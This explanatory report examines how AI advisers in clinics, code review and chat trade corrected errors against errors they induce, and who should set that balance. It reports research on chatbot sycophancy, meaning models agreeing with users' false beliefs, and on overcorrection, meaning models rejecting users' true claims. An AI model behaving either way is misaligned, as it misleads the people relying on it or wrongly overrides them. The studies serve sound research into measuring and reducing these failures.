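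Pushing clinicians to clear their red alerts could also raise the harm rate, because a clinician who wants a better score may follow bad advice as readily as good. One clinician complained that the tool kept showing red for injected drugs even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. The safety review by Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians using the first version were more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice. In the later trial they were more selective, acting at least partly on 78% of the sound red alerts and 60% of the unsafe ones, but they fully followed about a fifth of each kind. The trial didn't compare clinicians with and without coaching, so it can't show whether coaching makes them more selective or just more obedient.

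### Code review: from more bugs to fewer false alarms

Developers usually have a colleague review new code before they add it to a product. OpenAI has built AI reviewers for this since at least 2024, when *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a model trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Versions that caught more real bugs also invented more, because a review that makes more claims is more likely both to identify a given bug and to include a false claim.

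McAleese and colleagues used a bonus for length to control how CriticGPT balanced finding real bugs against inventing false ones. The system drafted 28 versions of each review, scored their quality, and added a set number of points for every comment. A larger bonus favoured longer reviews, which found more real bugs but also invented more false ones. When human contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, often by deleting some, the reviews were about as thorough as the model's own but contained fewer false claims, a combination the model could not achieve alone at any setting. The researchers said they didn't know which balance was best.

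*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer built into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By late 2025 OpenAI had chosen to put *precision*, the share of comments that are right, ahead of *recall*, the share of real bugs that get a comment. It accepted somewhat lower recall because developers ignore or switch off a reviewer that is often wrong, and the reviewer then catches no bugs at all.

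Their reasoning comes down to a formula. The value of a comment is

(chance it is right) × (cost it saves) − (cost of checking it) − (chance it is wrong) × (cost of a false alarm).

A comment is therefore worth making only if the chance that it is right exceeds

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm).

Suppose a developer needs 10 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm does additional harm equivalent to 20 minutes of lost work. If the bug would take an hour to fix later, the reviewer should comment when it is at least 37.5% sure. If the bug would take ten hours, 5% is enough. If it is a typo that would take five minutes, the comment isn't worth making even when the reviewer is certain. So the best threshold depends on how serious the bug is, and a single cap on false alarms would suppress some warnings worth checking.

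Checking can take far longer than ten minutes. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Trębacz (2025) recalled dismissing several of the reviewer's comments as wrong and realising only after an hour's work that they were right.

Higher precision also increases developers' trust, an advantage the formula leaves out unless lost trust is counted in the harm of a false alarm. If a reviewer flags 60% of bugs but raises so many false alarms that developers act on only half of its good comments, 30% of the bugs get fixed. If a stricter reviewer flags 45% and developers act on 80% of its good comments, 36% get fixed, so in this example a limit on false alarms would increase corrections. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published any that show how acceptance changes with precision.

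The model also caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could read all of a project's code and run programs, instead of seeing only the proposed change. Developers can still choose how to balance missed bugs against false alarms by instructing the reviewer to report only the most certain and critical problems, as many findings as possible, or something in between.

When OpenAI trains models to write code, it makes the opposite choice and uses automated checks meant to catch as many mistakes as possible. Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for these checks to be oversensitive in training, where no developer has to read the false alarms and grow tired of them.

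In October 2025 the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every change within the company. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of their reactions to comments were positive. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a code change.

These figures measure acceptance, which is only a loose measure of corrections. In response to a comment, a developer may change code that was fine, which would be an AI-induced error. A developer may also ignore a comment that was right. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer changes needed a bug fix afterwards, but they give no numbers for this and don't say how often a comment made good code worse.

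They worry because some developers have begun to treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. The preference for precision makes that mistake more dangerous, because a reviewer that flags only fairly certain bugs also misses more real ones.

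## Do chatbots that contradict users more also contradict them wrongly?

When researchers train or instruct a chatbot to resist users' false claims, it usually rejects more of their true claims as well. But some methods have made chatbots better at both rejecting false claims and accepting true ones, so at least part of the conflict arises because chatbots are bad at telling which claims are true.

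*Sycophancy* here means agreeing with a user's false belief, and *overcorrection* means rejecting a user's true one. If the user's belief is their unaided judgment, sycophancy is a missed correction, and overcorrection risks an AI-induced error, which occurs if the user gives up the true belief.

| | Chatbot agrees | Chatbot objects |
|---|---|---|
| **User's belief is true** | Genuine agreement | Overcorrection |
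| **User's belief is false** | Sycophancy | Attempted correction |

A test that measures only overcorrection would give a perfect score to a chatbot that agrees with everything, and a test that measures only sycophancy would give one to a chatbot that objects to everything. Some evaluations still score changes in only one direction. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts how often a model drops a right answer when a user disputes it, but leaves out changes from wrong to right because they are "not clearly an error". A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on this measure, even if it kept all its wrong ones.

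### Training models to resist

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested for overcorrection in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. They took 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly, added a message in which the user tentatively suggested the right answer, and counted how often the models accepted it. The table compares these results with the models' accuracy on other questions, where the user suggested something false. Each cell gives the figures for Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, in that order.

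| Method | Right despite a false claim | True corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7%, 8%, 12% | Not reported |
| Prompt to think step by step | 4%, 9%, 8% | 75%, 61%, 73% |
| Fine-tuning on disagreement | 20%, 24%, 22% | 35%, 27%, 47% |
| GRPO | 28%, 31%, 37% | 48%, 36%, 50% |
| SMART | 48%, 43%, 50% | 72%, 65%, 80% |

Fine-tuning here means further training on invented examples of disagreeing with false claims. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct final answers. SMART, which Beigi and colleagues designed, also rewards each reasoning step according to how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the correct answer.

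Compared with the step-by-step prompt, which involves no training, both fine-tuning and GRPO made the models reject more false claims but also more true ones. Fine-tuning raised accuracy under false claims by 14 to 16 points and lowered the acceptance of true corrections by 27 to 40 points. GRPO beat fine-tuning on both measures for all three models, and SMART beat GRPO on both, so the fine-tuned models were far from the best balance available to them.

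The size of the loss is uncertain because the comparison doesn't include how often the untreated models accepted true claims. They followed false claims so readily that they would probably have accepted most true ones too. All three models are also small and old by the standards of 2026.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that training models only to resist wrong answers made them much worse at accepting right ones. Training them only to accept right answers weakened their resistance to wrong ones, and training on both gave the best overall accuracy.

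Training a model both to resist pressure and to use evidence doesn't always work. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguished bare pressure, where a user names a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure, from evidence, where the model receives a note supporting the right answer. They trained four open models on four datasets, for 16 combinations. Training only against pressure made models yield less in 12 combinations, but in nine of those the models also became worse at using evidence to correct their mistakes, for at least one way of presenting the evidence. Training for both goals failed to improve both in seven of the 16.

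For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the results depended heavily on the task. On fact-checking questions, training it to resist pressure cut yielding by 33 points and the use of evidence by about 50. On questions about obscure people and works, training it both to resist pressure and to use evidence cut yielding by 47 points and raised the use of evidence by 14 to 20.

### Telling models not to agree

An easier approach is to add an instruction. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches, along with a user's right or wrong belief about the answer. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. The researchers then told the models not to go along with the user unless the facts supported it. The table shows how many percentage points this instruction added to the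 share of right answers.

| Model | When the user was wrong | When the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +2.7 | −1.1 |
| Qwen with reasoning | +7.2 | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek with reasoning | −3.2 | −6.7 |
| Doubao | −4.3 | −10.2 |
| Doubao with reasoning | −4.5 | −3.6 |

The instruction made every model less accurate when the user was right, and only Qwen became more accurate when the user was wrong. Doubao without reasoning agreed with 12% of false beliefs, down from 22%, but it answered "uncertain" more often (50%, up from 36%) rather than correcting more of them.

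After the instruction, Qwen with reasoning seems to ignore the user's belief. Its accuracy fell from 71% to 64% when the user was right and rose from 56% to 63% when the user was wrong. On these numbers, the instruction raises overall accuracy only if users are right less than about 52% of the time, and most users who volunteer a belief are presumably right more often than that.

The wording of the instruction may matter. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found in *SWAY* that telling six models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking the models to consider how they would answer if the user had assumed the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and they still responded to genuine evidence.

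### Is sycophancy a kind of updating?

One explanation for these losses is that models use the same process to give in to users and to learn from them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that sycophancy is a failure of *in-context updating*, the generally useful process by which a model revises its answers in response to information in the conversation. On this view, the model gives an unsupported claim too much weight rather than trying to please anyone.

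In one test, four leading models received questions they could answer, along with a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models followed the claim more often when it came from a credible outside source, such as a lookup tool, than from the user. Telling them that the user would see their answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models agree mainly to win approval.

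Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted the same position from a user and from a reliable source. On half of the questions, the model had been wrong and the position was right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' positions and 27% of reliable sources' positions, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it also rarely adopted reliable sources' positions. Warning models only about users lowered both rates. Because the rates combine right and wrong positions, they measure how willing each model is to change its answer, not how well it chooses when to do so.

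The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on two small open models. Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) whose removal would most reduce sycophantic replies, excluding those that mattered for ordinary answers. They set 1,000 weights to zero, about one in ten million. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and wordings, and general abilities barely changed. But the models also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources, which the researchers hadn't used to choose the weights.

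The weights for sycophancy and for updating from reliable sources overlap only partly. Searches to suppress each one had about a third of their 1,000 weights in common, while two searches for sycophancy that used different examples shared 70% to 85%. Ma and colleagues also found shared components in their models. When they removed the part shared by the two internal signals they were adjusting, the number of settings that improved the use of evidence without increasing yielding rose from five to ten out of 36.

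### Evidence for separate mechanisms

Other experiments suggest that designers could reduce sycophancy without reducing genuine agreement. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared models' internal activity when they agreed with true claims and with false ones. The two kinds of agreement looked almost identical in the early layers but were clearly distinct by the middle layers. Adding the pattern for sycophantic agreement to the activity of one Qwen model changed its sycophantic agreement by an average of 17 percentage points, and its genuine agreement and praise by about one point or less.

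This is limited evidence that sycophancy can be removed. The main experiments used only questions that the models could already answer, so sycophancy started near zero. The researchers showed that they could selectively increase it, not that they could remove it. Genuine agreement in these experiments also meant confirming something the model already knew, which is easier than accepting a correction of its own mistake. In a harder test that did not restrict the questions this way, the adjustments were still selective, but less so.

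Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, traced sycophancy to a small set of *attention heads*, components that move information between parts of a text. In Llama-3.1-8B, these heads pass on the user's stated opinion several layers before the model retrieves its answer. Switching off a few of them eliminated most sycophantic agreement and hardly affected accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion.

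That result separates the user's opinion from the model's own knowledge, but not true opinions from false ones. The main experiments used only false opinions. A model that can't register the user's opinion would presumably also miss true corrections, so it would contradict the user whenever its own answer was wrong and the user's was right.

The two lines of research may therefore conflict less than they seem to. True and false claims from a user produce different activity in a model that has learned the correct answer, because it can compare each claim with that answer. Otherwise, the model may be unable to tell them apart unless the user gives evidence.

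### How the chatbot words its objection

An objection corrects a belief only if the user notices and accepts it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how an objection's phrasing affects this with 300 online workers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each person rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a chatbot's response to each. Depending on the group, the responses refuted the statement explicitly, objected indirectly, affirmed it and then objected indirectly, or only affirmed it.

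Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved beliefs in the right direction. Even after it, English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate only 47% of the time, and German speakers 44%. After indirect objections, the figure was 29% in both groups. Among Chinese speakers, the only responses that significantly changed beliefs were those that affirmed the statement before objecting indirectly. The Chinese speakers also had more education than the other groups, so language may not explain the difference.

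The objections were easy to miss. Chatbots' responses to this kind of request averaged 47 lines, of which two or three contained an objection, and participants had been told to pick out search terms. A chatbot can therefore pass a sycophancy test by objecting and still fail to correct the user's mistake.

Blunter wording probably makes wrong objections more persuasive too, although this experiment didn't test that, because every statement in it was false. If so, a chatbot that often objects to true statements would induce more errors by speaking bluntly. When the researchers made models begin their replies with "Wait a minute", the models objected to more false statements, but some also objected to more true ones.

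### Fixed tradeoff or poor discrimination?

Lee's *Room to Reconsider* (2026) offers the clearest way to tell the two apart. Lee asked small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Because the challenge was the same whether the model was right or wrong, it gave no information about whether the answer was correct.

Qwen3-4B abandoned 8% of its right answers and fixed 12% of its wrong ones when its replies were limited to 96 tokens (word fragments), and its accuracy fell slightly. When the limit was 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 14% and fixed 43%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. On a set of science questions, the higher limit raised the share of mistakes fixed from 21% to 50% while the share of right answers abandoned stayed at 3.6%, which could not happen if fixing more mistakes always meant abandoning more right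 answers.

When the model had to answer without reasoning, however, its rates of abandoning right answers and fixing wrong ones rose and fell together. Lee adjusted the model's internal activity until it stopped abandoning right answers, and the share of mistakes it fixed dropped from 14% to 1.5%. Lee could make the model keep or change its answer, but no available signal predicted reliably enough which it should do. Making the adjustment only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 for a perfect classifier.

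More reasoning does not always make a model better at telling users' true claims from false ones. Beigi and colleagues found that prompting models to think step by step did little to help them resist false claims. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning made all three Chinese models they tested more likely to move from "uncertain" to a user's wrong answer. Qwen did so in 56% of the cases where it started out uncertain.

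Most of the losses in these experiments therefore seem to come from poor discrimination. SMART, training for both goals and longer replies each improved one behavior with little or no harm to the other in at least some settings. Models already on their frontier could not have improved this way. But none of these methods eliminated both kinds of error. Better training can help a model use what it has learned and weigh the reasons a user gives. When the model lacks the knowledge to answer and the user offers only an opinion, it can do little more than estimate how often such users are right, and any rule that makes it defer less will reject some true beliefs along with the false ones.

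## Who should choose the balance?

Whoever sets an AI's threshold also decides how many induced errors to accept for each correction. The same harm cap can reflect very different values depending on who uses the AI, even though a cap seems to make the trade-off explicit.

### The exchange rate behind a harm cap

Take a question with two possible answers and an AI that overrides people automatically. The threshold marks the weakest evidence that still triggers an override. If the designer chose it deliberately, an override on that evidence should be only just worth making, so that

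The two risks are balanced when the chance that the person is wrong, multiplied by the harm from an uncorrected error, equals the chance that the person is right, multiplied by the harm from an induced error.

Rearranging this gives the *implied exchange rate*, the number of uncorrected errors that count as much as one induced error. It equals the odds that the person is wrong, given the evidence at the threshold. By Bayes' rule, those odds are the likelihood ratio times the odds before the AI saw the evidence:

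exchange rate = likelihood ratio at the threshold × (1 − *p*)/*p*,

where *p* is the share of answers that people get right alone.

In the worked example, where the two bell curves are 1.5 apart, a 1% harm cap puts the threshold at a likelihood ratio of 10.6. People who are right 80% of the time are wrong with odds of 1 to 4, so for them the cap amounts to counting an induced error as about 2.7 times as bad as an uncorrected one. For people who are right 95% of the time, the odds are 1 to 19 and an induced error counts as only 0.56 times as bad. The last column of the table gives the cap that would suit someone who always counts an induced error as twice as bad as an uncorrected one.

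| Right without the AI | Exchange rate under a 1% cap | Exchange rate under a 5% cap | Cap for an exchange rate of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.1 | 2.6 | 6.9% |
| 80% | 2.7 | 0.96 | 1.6% |
| 95% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.07% |

The same cap can therefore imply different priorities. With people who are right 95% of the time, an AI that uses all of its 1% cap will override answers that have only a 36% chance of being wrong. A hospital that set the cap for trainees and then gave the same system to specialists would have reversed its priorities without noticing. The exchange rate also changes with a better AI. If the curves are 2.5 apart, a 1% cap for people who are right 80% of the time implies a rate of 3.7.

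A threshold on the probability that the person is wrong expresses fixed values, as long as the AI's probabilities are accurate. For an exchange rate of 2, the AI should override the person when that probability exceeds two thirds. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) bases its threshold on values in this way when it studies whether to offer a donated kidney to patients in the usual order or out of order. It weights each of the two possible mistakes by how bad it is and derives the threshold from the ratio of the weights. It plans to report results for seven ratios from 0.1 to 9, across which the threshold falls from 91% to 10%.

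A cap sets an exchange rate between one patient's error and another's, whether or not anyone intended it to. This holds even though the designer may have chosen the cap to avoid alert fatigue, or may refuse on principle to make such trades.

### Is an induced error worse than an uncorrected one?

Suppose two errors do the same damage, but the AI induced one and failed to correct the other. An exchange rate above 1 requires some reason to treat the induced error as worse.

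Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing the same harm. A hospital that installs an AI helps cause the errors the AI induces, while its doctors' other mistakes would have happened anyway. This argument applies better to the hospital than to the doctor, who makes the final decision in both cases. It also applies less well when an AI's advice leads a doctor to withhold a treatment the patient needs, because the patient then suffers from a disease that nobody stopped, which looks more like allowing harm than doing it.

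Induced errors also harm different people from those whom corrections help, and nobody asked the people harmed whether they accepted that risk. If no patient knows before the consultation which group they will be in, one answer is that everyone gains from a lower overall chance of a wrong diagnosis. That answer fails when some patients can tell in advance that they are more likely to be harmed, as the second type of patient could in Donahue and colleagues' example.

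Accountability is a more practical reason. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, recall the self-driving taxis that the General Motors company Cruise ran in San Francisco. In September 2023, a report found that they had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human-driven ride-hail cars. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California withdrew Cruise's licence and General Motors took the taxis off the road everywhere. Lehner and Yeo stress that a human driver would not have made this mistake, and that overall safety rates seem to have played little part in the decision. (California's regulators also accused Cruise of withholding footage of the dragging, so they weren't reacting only to the accident.)

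Cruise also illustrates the argument from trust. If a few induced errors make people abandon a system, they lose all of its future corrections.

However, the person affected suffers the same loss whether or not AI induced the error. A woman whose cancer goes untreated is harmed just as much if her doctor missed it unaided. Giving extra weight to induced errors also leaves more people with wrong answers, as happened in the worked example when the cap fell from 5% to 1%.

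Trust and accountability matter largely because of their consequences, which a designer can count directly, for instance by estimating how many corrections will be lost if people stop using the system. Adding a further penalty would count those consequences twice. The distinction between doing and allowing harm, and the complaint of people who bear a risk for others' benefit, don't reduce to consequences in this way. These two arguments may justify an exchange rate above 1, but a designer can't derive a specific rate from either.

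### What each candidate knows and risks

Five parties could plausibly choose the number.

| Candidate | Knows most about | Stands to gain or lose | Errors it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The AI's scores and frontier | Sales and reputation | Mainly induced errors that customers notice |
| Hospital or other institution | Local accuracy, workload and uptake | Money, staff time, lawsuits | Both kinds, though induced ones attract more blame |
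| Regulator | Results across products and places | Public confidence | Neither directly, but it takes the blame for products it allowed |
| Professional user | The case at hand | Time, standing, liability | Its own mistakes, with or without the AI |
| Affected person | His or her own values and circumstances | Health, money or freedom | Both kinds, in full |

Developers have the most technical knowledge but the least claim to choose the balance for everyone else. They can draw the frontier, but they don't know how accurate a particular clinic's staff are, and they don't live with the results. They often choose anyway, as OpenAI did when it set the default for its code reviewer. With language models, it may be hard even to tell where the choice was made. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) point out in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner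 of ChatGPT, on the preferences of about 40 contractors. That changes the question from which values a model contains to whose values they are.

Hospitals know more about local conditions, but their interests can differ from their patients'. Lehner and Yeo illustrate this with invented figures for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have cancer. With an AI, clinicians find 25 cancers they would otherwise have missed and miss 10 they would have found. They also avoid 90 false alarms and raise 70 new ones. If only these outcomes are counted, the value per patient rises from 0.18 to 0.40.

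The hospital's own total, however, falls to 0.15. Lehner and Yeo assume that a review identifies 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI, since a missed cancer prompts an inquiry, but only 1% of those detected because of it. The hospital loses 30 points in blame and lawsuits for each induced miss that comes to light and gains 5 for each correction that does. A missed cancer scores 12 points lower than a detected one, whatever the cause, but the hospital loses an expected 24 more if the AI induced the miss. On these figures, a hospital acting in its own interest would use an exchange rate of about 3 for missed cancers.

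Institutions can sometimes avoid the blame by changing how they use the AI. In Lehner and Yeo's simulations, clinicians prevented AI-induced misses by accepting the AI's confident positive readings and ignoring its negative ones. The hospital and patients both gained, but patients gained about 15% less than when clinicians accepted confident readings of both kinds.

A regulator can make the choice public. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certification scheme in which someone outside the developer must set the acceptable failure level before testing begins. It compares this with IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard under which engineers set the required level of safety before they design a system. The level and the reasons for it would go on record, so regulators could audit them and affected people could challenge them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which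 is about American government agencies, also argues that tradeoffs between values need democratic approval. It warns of "values laundering", in which the apparent neutrality of a technical system hides a moral choice.

Both arguments explain why a public body should have a say, but they don't show that it should set one number for every clinic. A national 1% harm cap would mean an exchange rate of 7.1 in one clinic and 0.56 in another. Regulators may also lean towards strict caps, as hospitals do, because the public can see harm from an approved product more easily than the mistakes a looser setting would have corrected.

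### Whose risk, whose threshold?

The ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors argue that medical AI shouldn't have a built-in threshold for recommending follow-up. Many systems calculate the probability of a disease and recommend follow-up if it passes, say, 80%. According to Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), the doctor sees only the recommendation, not the probability or the threshold, which programmers often set. Some patients would do almost anything to avoid a missed cancer, while others mainly want to stay out of hospital. A hidden threshold gives patients no say in how these risks are balanced, which Creel and her co-authors consider a failure to respect their autonomy.

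They propose that patients answer a short questionnaire about such risks before the examination. The threshold might be 90% for a patient who dreads unnecessary treatment and much lower for one who dreads a missed diagnosis. In the lecture *Probability, Personalization, and Risk in Medical AI*, Creel describes two acceptable designs. The software can show the doctor the probability, or it can make a recommendation that takes the patient's values into account. Patient groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected approaches that left the doctor out.

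Creel also thinks that fixed thresholds discard information that could improve individual decisions, and that they make it harder for junior doctors to learn when to trust the device.

In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, the statisticians Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) similarly argue that no threshold is best everywhere, because the best one depends on the consequences of each mistake. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They estimate the chance of death or severe illness at 95% if a cancer goes undetected, 15% if doctors detect it, and 5% if surgeons operate on a harmless tumour as if it were cancer. Detecting a cancer therefore lowers that chance by 80 percentage points, 16 times as much as an unneeded operation raises it, so the best threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. The table converts their results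 into numbers per 1,000 patients, 410 of whom have cancer.

| Threshold | Cancers missed | Harmless tumours treated as cancer | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 | 238 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 | 138 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 157 |

A developer who only minimised the number of mistakes would choose a threshold of 31%. This choice is less neutral than it looks, because it treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unneeded operation. It leaves 41 more cancers undetected than the 6% threshold does.

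These arguments concern missed diseases and false alarms, which differ from uncorrected and induced errors because an AI can induce either kind of mistake. A single harm cap treats missed diseases and false alarms alike, although most patients would not. Suppose a patient considers a missed cancer 16 times as bad as an unneeded operation. If the doctor thinks the tumour is harmless, the AI should override the doctor when there is more than a 6% chance that the doctor is wrong. If the doctor thinks it is cancer, the AI should override only when that chance exceeds 94%. Counting induced errors double raises these thresholds to 11% and 97%. So how bad the patient considers each mistake matters far more here than whether induced errors are morally worse.

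### Reasons to keep a common threshold

Personal thresholds also have drawbacks. Two patients with identical scans could receive different advice, and an auditor who saw only the scans couldn't tell whether the difference came from the patients' wishes or a software fault. A hospital can solve this by recording each patient's threshold, but not in an emergency. Wynants and colleagues accept that fixed risk groups, each with a set response, work better when doctors must act at once.

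Workload raises a harder problem, because one patient's threshold can affect other patients. A woman who asks for follow-up at the slightest suspicion uses appointments that someone else may need more urgently. Wynants and colleagues note that false alarms do more harm where specialists have long waiting lists. A screening programme therefore has a legitimate interest in the threshold, even if every woman in it knows which threshold she prefers.

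There are fairness arguments both for and against a uniform threshold. A uniform threshold applies the same rule to everyone, whereas personal thresholds may favour patients who are confident enough to ask for more care. But a uniform threshold fits some people's values much better than others'. Creel recommends asking patients about their values, and warns that using software to infer those values from patients' backgrounds would amount to stereotyping.

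Asking people for their preferences is difficult too. In one established method, the *standard gamble*, people choose between living in poor health for certain and taking a treatment that will either restore full health or kill them. Someone who finds the two options equally good when the treatment has a 90% chance of success values the poor health at 0.9, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Yu and colleagues write that such methods take time and that the answers depend on how the interviewer frames the question. Health services therefore often use averages from population surveys, but an average can be wrong for the individual. Groups can also discuss their preferences and vote, though voting has well-known limits as a way of combining them.

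Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for the largest number of false alarms someone would accept to find one real case. A rough answer may be enough, because avoiding large mistakes matters more than precision. Suppose a person considers an induced error twice as bad as an uncorrected one, and the people using the AI are right 80% of the time. If the designer assumes an induced error is 1.5 times as bad, the AI loses about 8% of its value to that person. If the designer assumes it is 4 times as bad, the AI loses about 25%, and if the designer assumes the two are equally bad, it loses almost 60%.

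Some patients have no settled view or don't want to be asked, so every system still needs a default, which someone other than the patient must choose.

### When the user is not the person affected

Several of the systems described earlier let the user set the limits. In the multi-round algorithm of Noorani and colleagues, for example, the user defines harm. This respects the wishes of someone making a decision about their own life. In a clinic, however, the user is normally the doctor, so the guarantee holds for the doctor's definition of harm, whether or not the patient shares it.

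Yu and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who is short for his age but has no clear hormone deficiency. Growth hormone might add two centimetres to his height or nothing, and it would require two years of daily injections and carry a small risk of side effects. The boy may think even a slight gain is worth it, while the doctor or the insurer may not. When Yu and colleagues told GPT-4 to take the part of the doctor, the insurer or the parents, it adopted that perspective. Adjustable limits make an AI serve whoever adjusts them, but they can't reconcile parties who want different things.

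The gap widens when the user gains from refusing someone. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* reports that health insurers have begun automating decisions about which care to authorise, and that patients and clinicians have sued. An insurer might set a strict cap on wrongly approved claims and a loose one on wrongly refused claims, and its system could meet both caps.

In criminal justice, even a well-meaning user may learn about only one kind of mistake. Lehner and Yeo imagine that a parole board replaces COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool, with a more accurate one. If the new tool leads to the release of someone who then commits a serious crime, journalists can discover that the old tool would have advised against it. But nobody finds out when the new tool keeps someone in prison who would have committed no crime. A board that adjusted its limits in response to the mistakes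 it heard about would keep tightening the rules for release. Lehner and Yeo suggest running both tools side by side, so that people also learn about the old tool's mistakes.

Disclosure would at least show affected people whose interests the system favors. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposed label that reports how a clinical AI behaves on test cases where values conflict, and whether its choices are closer to those of most patients or most insurers. But a label wouldn't let patients change the setting, and few patients can choose their hospital's software.

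### What the law requires

American and European rules both address *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. None of the provisions described here sets a maximum harm rate or a minimum correction rate.

In the United States, Congress has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it revised in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images, such as mammograms, doesn't qualify. To be exempt, software must also let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

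The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes what changed. Software that gives a single recommendation can now qualify, whereas the 2022 version required more than one. The FDA no longer rules out risk scores entirely, and its examples include some scores for heart disease. But it still treats software as a device if clinicians must respond immediately, for example within 24 hours. The FDA now discusses automation bias under the requirement for independent review, and Cooley criticises it for citing only one article, from 2004, in support of this concern.

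The exemption assumes that a doctor who can check the AI's reasoning will catch its mistakes. Experiments only partly support this. Raters in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* saw explanations and still changed many of their right answers to wrong ones.

The European Union's AI Act has more detailed requirements for *high-risk* systems, a category that covers many uses in medicine, education and criminal justice. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires that the risk remaining after safety measures be "judged to be acceptable". Providers, the companies that supply the systems, must test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance and that suit the system's purpose, but the Act gives no values for these thresholds. *Article 15* requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. A provider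 could comply by reporting overall accuracy, which doesn't show how many errors the system induces.

The oversight rules in the European Commission's *Article 14* require providers to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias and to disregard or reverse the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that although the provider must enable this awareness, the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, where workload and training also affect it. They add that a breach would be hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been. They recommend that technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people use AI.

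Most of those standards don't exist yet. Standards bodies had published one, on quality management, by October 2026, when the European Parliament updated its briefing *AI Act* (2025). Legislators have postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as criminal justice, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. MedTech Europe (2026), an industry association, lobbied for medical devices to follow their own sector's law instead, but the 2026 amendment kept them under the high-risk rules. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes a separate proposal from December 2025 to apply the Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

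Both bodies of law address induced errors more than missed corrections. Article 14 covers relying too much on an AI but not relying on it too little. Article 9 covers risks that arise from using the system, which may not include a doctor's own mistake that a looser threshold would have caught. Providers therefore have a legal as well as a commercial reason to choose a strict threshold.

### Dividing the authority

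No single group has both the knowledge and the standing to choose the balance alone, but several groups can divide the choice between them. A public body could set a minimum level of protection, and institutions, professionals and patients could choose among the settings that meet it.

The minimum should be an exchange rate rather than a harm rate, since a fixed harm rate means different things in different places. For instance, a regulator could forbid automatic overrides unless the person is more likely to be wrong than right, which sets the minimum at 1. It could also set a maximum of 4, so that fear of blame doesn't lead hospitals to give up nearly all corrections. The table shows what this range would allow in the worked example.

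| Right without the AI | Exchange rate 1: harm, corrections | Exchange rate 4: harm, corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.7%, 43% | 0.5%, 14% |
| 95% | 0.3%, 11% | 0.01%, 2% |

This rule depends on accurate probabilities, so the regulator would also need to check their accuracy in use, separately for each social group. If the AI only advises, the check has to cover the decisions people make with it. Where mistakes differ greatly in severity, as with ovarian tumours, the regulator would need a separate limit for each direction of override.

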